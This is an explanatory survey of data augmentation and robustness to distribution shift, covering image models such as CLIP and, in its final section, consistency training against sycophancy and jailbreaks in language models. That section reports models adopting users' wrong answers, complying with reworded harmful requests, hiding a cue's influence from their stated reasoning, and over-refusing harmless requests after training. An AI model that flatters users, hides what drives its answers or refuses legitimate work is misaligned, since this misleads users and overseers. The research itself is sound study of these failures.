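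Accuracy losses on individual classes matter more when the mix of classes changes. A network that confuses wheels with cars may do well on ImageNet, where wheels are one class in a thousand, but fail in a car-parts warehouse. Cropping may also encourage networks to rely on the wrong features. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier findings that smaller crops make networks rely more on texture, and that standard augmentation can increase their reliance on spurious features.

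### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues (2020) proposed two general properties, affinity and diversity, to distinguish good augmentations from bad ones whatever the shift. Affinity is high if a model trained on unaltered data remains accurate on altered data. Diversity is high if the altered data are hard to fit, so that the training loss stays high. In their account, a good augmentation combines the two by making the data more varied without making them too unlike the originals.

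This account addresses in-distribution accuracy, and the linear example shows why it may not extend to distribution shift. The plain model's error is 1.28 on copies with a randomised s and 0.28 on copies with a randomised r, so randomising r, the reliable feature, has the higher affinity. Randomising s has the higher diversity, because the error after training on the altered copies is 0.50, compared with 0.20 when r is randomised. Affinity therefore favours the harmful augmentation and diversity favours the helpful one, but neither takes into account which feature will change. Minimal sample distance does, but it requires examples of the shift.

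### The flat-minima account

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* offers a theory that is meant to cover distribution shifts in general. A trained network is at a flat minimum if its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. The argument has three steps:

1. A small change to the input has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights.
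2. A network with low loss on all slightly altered copies of its training images therefore also has low loss under small changes to its weights, so its minimum is flat.
3. A flatter minimum gives a lower upper limit on the error on new data.

The limit has the form

error on new data < error on augmented training data + ½ × Div + complexity term

Div measures the difference between the training data and the new data. The complexity term shrinks when the altered copies cover a wider area around each original.

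The theorem holds only if every image within some distance of the original has a non-zero probability of occurring as an altered copy, and if the label stays the same, which excludes mixup. The comparison of flatness also applies only to networks with zero training error. It guarantees that the least flat of these networks is at least as flat with augmentation as without it, though it may be no flatter.

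The theory predicts that an augmentation will fail if it produces no copies close to the original. To test this, the paper measured how many altered CIFAR-100 images lay within a distance of 0.5 of their originals. StyleAug is a form of random style transfer. PACS and OfficeHome test networks on an image style missing from their training data, such as sketches or clip art.

| Training method | Copies near the original | CIFAR-100-C error | PACS accuracy | OfficeHome accuracy |
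|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 59.1% | 79.8% | 68.2% |
| AugMix | 9.93% | 42.6% | 82.1% | 68.5% |
| RandAugment | 3.78% | 46.6% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 35.1% | 79.5% | 63.7% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 62.3% | 64.4% | 44.7% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 70.9% | 83.7% | 64.5% |

On CIFAR-100-C, the two methods with almost no nearby copies did worse than plain training, as predicted. DeepAugment has many nearby copies on ImageNet and lowered corruption error there from 69.4% to 56.7%, which also fits the prediction. But PixMix does not fit the paper's further claim that more nearby copies mean more robustness, because it has far fewer nearby copies than AugMix but a lower corruption error.

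The theory explains changes of style less well. StyleAug produces no nearby copies, yet it has the highest accuracy on PACS, probably because it randomises texture and colour, which differ between photographs, paintings and cartoons. But StyleAug lowered accuracy on OfficeHome, where the styles also differ, so this explanation is incomplete too.

Flatness also does not reliably predict robustness. By one of the paper's three measures, DeepAugment led to the flattest minimum of all the methods on CIFAR-10, but its corruption error was slightly higher than plain training's.

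Applying the theorem to real shifts raises two further problems. Both involve the term ½ × Div, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of images. First, if a program can reliably tell a new hospital's images from the old ones, this term is close to 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is below roughly 100%. Second, augmentation doesn't change this term.

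The condition on nearby copies is also stricter than what the paper tests. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, while AugMix makes each copy from at most a few dozen random choices, so its copies can't fill the whole neighbourhood of an image. Adding Gaussian noise to every pixel fills that neighbourhood and meets the condition exactly. Yet Yin and colleagues found that training with such noise lowered accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images by 18 points.

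## What do web-scale pretraining and generated images add for vision?

Augmentation adds variety to the images a researcher already has, whereas web-scale pretraining starts from more varied images, such as photographs, drawings and adverts from across the internet. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It learned from 400 million captioned images and was far more robust to natural shifts than ImageNet networks trained with augmentation.

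CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for an image and its own caption similar. In a batch of N pairs, let s(i, j) be the scaled similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

−log [exp(s(i, i)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, N)))]

If an image has a similarity of 4 to its own caption and of 2 and 1 to two others, the fraction is about 0.84 and the loss is about 0.17. Each caption has a corresponding loss over all the images. This is contrastive pretraining with a caption in place of the second altered copy of the image.

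To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the most similar one. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

The table compares a small version of CLIP with the ResNet-50 networks from earlier sections. The CLIP figures are from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

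| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 36.1% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 63.4% | 69.2% | 31.4% |

CLIP is the least accurate of the three on ImageNet but by far the most accurate on the other two test sets. It also does well on shifts where augmentation provided no effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about 6.

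### Why is CLIP robust?

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet networks in several ways, any of which might explain its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined them separately:

- Captions: They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the text and another on the usual labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's.
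- Contrastive loss: Networks pretrained on ImageNet with SwAV and similar methods had little or no effective robustness.
- Prompts: Some wordings of the text prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would.
- Number of images: Earlier experiments, including those by Taori and colleagues, had already found no influence on effective robustness.
- Choice of images: Networks trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images, had more effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

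The YFCC result barely depended on language. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on all the captions.

They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images. The SwAV result also suggests that training a network only on ImageNet photographs does not prepare it for natural shifts, even if it learns to treat altered copies of an image alike.

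### Had CLIP already seen the test images?

The web contains many drawings, so ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, may not be real distribution shifts for CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% when they searched ImageNet's training set.

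To measure how much such images matter, they trained new CLIP models on a reduced dataset:

1. Remove duplicates from LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million images, and add ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar ImageNet training image, using an existing CLIP model to measure similarity.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that one.
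4. Train CLIP from scratch on the rest.

This removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network with the same ImageNet accuracy but trained only on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14%. CLIP originally scored about 36 points above that, and the most similar images account for only about 5 of those points.

However, the procedure can delete a sketch of a dog that resembles a test image and still leave millions of other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the images in one of the reduced datasets were still renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They tried to remove all renditions by sorting 19,000 LAION images by hand, training classifiers on them to recognise photographs and renditions, and using the classifiers to collect 57 million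 photographs.

The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on datasets of the same size. The photograph column covers five test sets, and the rendition column covers seven.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.6% | 40.7% |

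Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by almost half. The gap is larger on test sets with images of the wrong style removed (17.8% against 39.6%). Most of CLIP's success on drawings therefore depends on having drawings in its training data, though not necessarily drawings of the same objects.

Probably only 8% to 14% of the random images are renditions, compared with 23% of the mixed dataset, yet the two models perform equally well. This resembles the finding by Mintun and colleagues that a few similar training images are enough to protect against a corruption. But the random set also has many ambiguous images, such as photographs with drawn elements, and these may have helped.

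Removing renditions did not reduce effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mainly of photographs, so exposure to drawings can't explain CLIP's robustness on these datasets. Web photographs may vary more than ImageNet's in viewpoint, lighting and background. Testing this would require removing some of that variety, which is harder to define than a drawing style.

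### Can other styles replace the missing one?

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on photographs and a controlled selection of styles from DomainNet, then tested all the models on the same classes of sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
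| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of classes outside DomainNet instead | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles closed about 43% of the gap between the first and last rows. Variety in style can therefore help with a style the model has never seen, which is also the hope behind style transfer. But when doodles were the missing style, the other styles did not help enough for the model to recognise them.

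Adding sketches of some classes to the training data made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut, in which the model learns that every sketch shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. In their next experiment, adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test raised accuracy, which supports this explanation.

Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP was consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers, although both benefited from more styles. Fang and colleagues had found no such advantage, so the role of captions is less settled than that of images.

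### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C has the same problem as ImageNet-R. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage are easy to find in LAION. A web-trained network may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it saw similar corruptions in training, not because it can handle new ones.

Their replacement, LAION-C, has six distortions meant to be very rare on the web:

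- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares alternately lighter and darker.

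Each LAION-C distortion comes in five strengths, and the task is to assign each image to one of 16 broad classes. Li and colleagues compared the datasets using the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much two image collections differ in a network's internal representation. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

They tested 58 vision models, two multimodal language models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The table gives some of the results. The CLIP and EVA-G models had further training on labelled images.

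| Model or observer | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, large version | 57.8% | 52.6% | 68.2% | 98.6% |
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 84.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 53.1% |
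| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 63.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions. This is good evidence that web-trained models can handle corruptions they have not seen, but the size of their lead is uncertain. The stickers hide 66% to 92% of the object, and the models probably use the visible background, which would not help with an object in an unusual place.

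The results for shapes and stickers are also inconsistent within the paper. One table gives a model's average on geometric shapes as 64.4%, but the same model's results at each distortion strength, in another table, average about 12%. On the other four distortions, EVA-G averages 67.6% and the best person 63.9%, so EVA-G's lead is much smaller than it is across all six.

LAION-C's distortions remove a lot of information, so low accuracy on the benchmark doesn't prove that they are unfamiliar. To check how much information remained, Li and colleagues trained a CLIP-based model on the distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity.

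GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites recent tests in which image distortions could still make vision-language models unreliable.

### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled data usually makes it more accurate on similar data but less robust. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the labelled data are much less varied than CLIP's pretraining images from the web, so the model can come to rely more on features that work only on the labelled data.

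A simple remedy is to average the original and fine-tuned models, as *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposed under the name WiSE-FT. If θ₀ are CLIP's original weights and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

With α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. According to *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), this averaging raises out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy without lowering in-distribution accuracy. It uses neither augmentation nor a consistency loss.

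Augmentation during fine-tuning can also help. Gao and colleagues used targeted augmentation to raise a fine-tuned CLIP's OOD scores by 1 to 2 points, but did not show whether this restored the performance lost in fine-tuning. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP on images with parts masked out, and compares this with training the network to match the outputs of a WiSE-FT model, which amounts to a consistency loss between two networks. Matching the outputs was significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the masked-image method was better still, especially on OOD data.

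*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) adapts a robot-control model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its method, DILL, uses augmented images and also trains the model to predict future internal representations that don't depend on the visual setting. On four kinds of visual change absent from its training data, DILL completed 69.1% of tasks, compared with 57.7% for the best competing model, OpenVLA-OFT.

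The same base model trained on the augmented images without the extra objective did worse than DILL on all four kinds of change, so augmentation alone does not explain DILL's result. OpenVLA-OFT did better than DILL under background and lighting changes, so DILL's advantage is more even performance across the four.

### Editing photographs with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text description. It can also start from a partly noised photograph and produce an edited version. Researchers can therefore change the setting of a training image without writing a program for that change.

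ALIA, short for Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation, does this with two other models. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how it can target a new setting:

1. A captioning model describes some example images from the new setting.
2. GPT-4 summarises the captions into a list of settings, leaving out the objects to be classified.
3. A diffusion model edits the training images to fit these descriptions, and each edited image keeps its label.

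For bird photographs, the list might contain "in a bamboo forest" or "on a rocky beach". ALIA is a form of targeted augmentation because it varies the background and is meant to preserve the bird. However, an edit may also change the bird's markings.

One test of ALIA used Waterbirds, a dataset built so that the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that ALIA's class-balanced accuracy was 7% higher than other augmentation methods', with similar in-distribution accuracy. Adding real images was the only approach that gave higher overall accuracy. Waterbirds is a favourable test for ALIA because the background is known to be the problem and is easy to describe in words.

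*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* uses feedback from the classifier to adjust the prompts for generating images. The paper criticises ALIA for never checking which images are difficult for the classifier, and reports better results than ALIA with fewer generated images.

### Generating whole training sets

A diffusion model can also generate images from scratch. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (Bansal and Grover, 2023) trains a classifier on a real dataset combined with a generated one. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi et al., 2023) fine-tunes the image generator Imagen on ImageNet. Adding Imagen's images to the real training set raises the ImageNet accuracy of both ResNets and transformers.

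That gain is in-distribution and may not carry over to other data. Fine-tuning the generator on ImageNet makes its images more like ImageNet's, which helps ImageNet accuracy but could remove some of the variety that would be useful under a shift.

Instead of generating images, a researcher could also search an image generator's training data for relevant real images and train on those directly. This is a stronger baseline for generated images than ordinary augmentation. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared retrieved and generated images, using a generator trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images. Training on the retrieved images gave significantly higher accuracy. The paper attributes the difference partly to visual artefacts and partly to generated images that show the wrong content.

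The comparison measured accuracy and left robustness to future work, so generated images could still be more useful under a shift. A generator can combine things that rarely occur together in photographs, such as the backpack in a wheat field in ImageNet-D, whereas a search can find only existing images. Generated images are also an option when the generator's training data are not public. Both approaches may be of little help with images from a new hospital scanner, because a web collection probably contains few such images to retrieve or to train a generator on.

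## Can consistency training make a language model ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt?

A chatbot that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong option if the user adds "I think the answer is B". Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. *Position* (2026) cites an example from a commercial product, OpenAI's decision to roll back a version of GPT-4o after its excessive agreement frustrated users.

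The same paper treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance, because the model's answer changes with something that should not affect it. Consistency training can target this directly by adding an irrelevant cue, such as the user's guess, to a question and training the model to answer both versions alike. In experiments since 2024, this training has made models much less likely to follow the kind of cue used in training. The effect is usually weaker for other cues, and models also learn to ignore cues that are correct.

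### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method known as BCT:

1. The model answers a question without any cue (the clean prompt).
2. A program adds a cue to the question. The cue points to a random option, so it is sometimes right.
3. Fine-tuning trains the model to give its answer from step 1 to the prompt with the cue.

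If the clean answer consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

−log p(y₁ | cued prompt) − log p(y₂ | cued prompt, y₁) − …

The method derives from Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA). Like UDA, it uses the output for the unaltered input as a fixed target and needs no labeled examples. But the model generates all the targets before training starts, so an error can't spread from batch to batch as it can in FixMatch.

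Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, on 10,000 examples in which the user suggests an answer, mixed with as many general instructions. They tested it on different sets of questions, with cues that always pointed to a wrong option. The score is the biased reasoning rate:

P(cued wrong answer | cue) − P(same answer | no cue)

The control model had further training on its own answers to prompts without cues.

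| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Wrongly answered example in the prompt | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two texts to be compared | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

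For "Are you sure?" and the order of texts, the score is how often the model changes its answer.

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and of the untrained cues by 37% on average. Further training without cues achieved about a third of each reduction, so the cues in the training prompts account for most of the benefit. When those prompts used a single wording of the cue instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction on untrained cues was only 20%.

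BCT did not make the model more consistent in general. When Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten different wordings, the model's answers varied slightly more after BCT than before, and the same happened with the control. Accuracy on prompts without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5% after BCT, but it fell to 61.1% with the control, so the cues don't seem to have caused the drop.

### Activation consistency training

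BCT trains the model's answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked whether it would be better to train the activations, the intermediate values inside the network. They first ran a test without any training. While Google's small Gemma 2 2B model read a question with a cue, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Overwriting the activations in a single layer raised it only to 65%.

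The 86% is probably close to the maximum. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of these questions wrong without any cue. If its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it will pick the suggested one by chance about 13% of the time.

Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to build this overwriting into the model's weights. Write h(t, l) for the activations at token t and layer l. The loss is

average over t and l of ‖h(t, l) for the cued prompt − h₀(t, l) for the clean prompt‖²

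Here h₀ comes from the model as it was before training. As in UDA, a stopped gradient keeps this target fixed, so training adjusts only the activations for the cued prompt.

The average covers only the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts. If the user states a preference before asking the question, these are the tokens of the question and its options. The cue's tokens have no counterparts in the clean prompt. When Irpan and colleagues trained on all token positions, training became unstable. The average still captures much of the cue's influence, because a token's activations depend on everything before it. But if the cue comes at the end of the prompt, few shared tokens follow it.

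### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods with two alternatives. The first is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the answer it gave without the cue to the answer it gave with the cue. The second, labelled "Old answers", is ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers from the experiments by Chua and colleagues. Each cell shows how often the model avoids the suggested wrong answer, followed by its accuracy without a cue, both in percent.

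| Model | No extra training | Old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
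| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

ACT and BCT each gained about 10 to 15 points on the four Gemma models. BCT also slightly raised ordinary accuracy on all four, while ACT lowered it by 2.4 points on the smallest and raised it on the others. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT gained 15 points, compared with 37 from overwriting activations directly.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, benefited least. BCT reduced its sycophancy by 3.2 points but lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. ACT reduced sycophancy by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Chance errors explain little of the remaining sycophancy, since a model with 90% accuracy should avoid a given wrong option about 97% of the time.

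DPO did best on the smallest model but made Gemini much more sycophantic. Fine-tuning Gemini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers lowered its accuracy by 24 points, which is a strong argument for having a model generate its own targets.

### Refusing harmful requests

Irpan and colleagues used the same methods on requests for harmful information. The clean prompt is a direct request the model refuses, and the altered copy is a version it answers. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages over two test sets of each kind.

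| Training | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.5% | 6.2% |
| Answers from an older Gemini model | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| DPO | 5.8% | 26.3% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 11.7% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 24.5% |

BCT was far more effective than ACT, but it led to refusals of about a quarter of the harmless requests. The tests contain only 191 harmless requests, all chosen because they look harmful, so the refusal rate in normal use should be much lower. The older model's answers worked well here, perhaps because it was only one generation behind. Combining ACT with BCT gave about the same results as BCT alone.

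### Attention, MLP and on-policy variants

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, apply a consistency loss to each part:

- Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure used in AugMix, between the attention weights for the clean and the cued prompt.
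- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) penalises the difference in direction between the MLP's activations for the two prompts.

Across five models, AttCT reduced the biased reasoning rate to an average of 1.9% of its original value, and MLPCT reduced it to 19%. Both did substantially better than BCT. ACT did best in a second sycophancy test, leaving 3% of the effect.

Training against one problem can make another worse. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep a Gemma model's responses calm after a user had repeatedly rejected its answers. The training raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%, possibly because it had learned to keep cooperating under pressure. Training with ACT, AttCT or MLPCT instead made its responses more distressed.

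Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change when the model generates the training text. In BCT, the model learns from answers written before training. In the on-policy version, it writes a new answer to the cued prompt at every step, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores each token:

log p(token | cued prompt) − log p_frozen(token | clean prompt)

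If the model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, their log probabilities differ by ln 8 ≈ 2.08, and training makes that token less likely. The model therefore gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes.

Across three models, 15.4% of answers followed the user's wrong suggestion before training, compared with 11.2% after BCT-style fine-tuning and 8.1% after on-policy training. In one case, the BCT-style fine-tuning also lowered the score on a mathematics test by 28 points, while on-policy training largely avoided such losses. The sycophancy test used new questions, but they came from the same collection and had the same prompt format as the training data, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar cues.

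BCT can also hide a cue's influence. The clean answers never mention a cue, so the model learns to leave cues out of its reasoning even when it still follows them. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) proposes RMCT, which uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model gives the cued answer with and without the cue, without constraining the wording of its reasoning. On untrained cues, RMCT reduced cue-following at least as much as BCT, and the models remained much more likely to mention the cue.

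### New cues and new positions

Each of these methods was introduced with its own data and tests. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same questions. The comparison is not fully independent, because Gupta also worked on the RMCT and AttCT papers.

All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the effect, and ACT and AttCT removed about half. The methods worked less well on five other types of cue, and BCT barely changed how often Llama followed them. Unseen cues are a distribution shift, much like the one that caused image networks trained on one kind of noise to fail on another.

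Even moving the trained cue can undo much of the benefit. In training, the cue always came before the question. Every method removed 80% to 100% of the cue's effect when it was in the same position in testing, but ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28% when it came after the answer options. Two thirds of the trained-cue test items had the cue somewhere other than at the front, which probably explains part of the gap between AttCT's modest result here and the near-complete success that Gautam and colleagues report.

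Varying the cue's position during training helped, as varied augmentation often does for images. When Gupta and colleagues used four positions in BCT training, the model also resisted cues at the end of the prompt. On Llama, however, this halved the benefit for cues at the front.

On Gemma, the control without cues achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in how often the model followed the trained cue, twice the share that Chua and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But it made Llama follow cues more often.

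Training also seems to weaken the cue's influence without removing the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues had identified a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values for the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

### When the cue is right

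A user's guess is sometimes relevant. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on its own and a particular user is right 80% of the time. The model would be 20 points less accurate if it ignored this user's guesses than if it adopted them. If the user were right only 30% of the time, ignoring them would be better. The same trade-off arises when augmentation randomises a feature.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether models learn this distinction. They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue and added a cue for either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the model followed each kind of cue on more than half of the questions. After training, it followed both far less, and correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The earlier evaluations of these methods used only wrong cues, so they could not have detected the reduced influence of correct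 ones.

This result follows from the objective, since a model that ignores every cue has a consistency loss of zero. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using the correct labels to choose BCT's targets, to teach the model to follow a cue when it was right. This mostly weakened the training, and the model still did not distinguish right cues from wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded only correct answers. The trained models kept their performance when the cue was right, but the method needs labels.

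Somebody has to decide which parts of a prompt are irrelevant, and the model may apply that decision too broadly. In one test by Chua and colleagues, where the correct response was to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT without the added instruction data. BCT also has no neutral prompt to copy from for some cues, such as the order of two texts, because the texts must appear in some order.

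### When the clean answer is wrong

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat its answer to the clean prompt, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model answers that 2 + 2 = 5 on the clean prompt, BCT trains it to give the same answer when a user suggests 4.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that were already sycophantic. They had fine-tuned the models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, which led the models to confirm wrong answers too. ACT then raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points, and BCT by 10.0. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, a split that chance could produce, so the evidence that BCT does harm is weak.

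Africa and Mani argue that these models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, so training reinforced the sycophancy. This explanation may be incomplete, because the clean prompt in their example is an arithmetic problem that doesn't include a user's answer to agree with.

The harm may also be limited to models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without this training. Averaged over their consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the versions without it and barely changed in the versions with it (−0.2 points).

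For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues avoided training the model to copy bad answers by keeping only prompts whose clean versions it already refused. This filtering is easy when a refusal is the right answer, but for factual questions it would require knowing which clean answers are correct. Consistency training would then lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't need labels.
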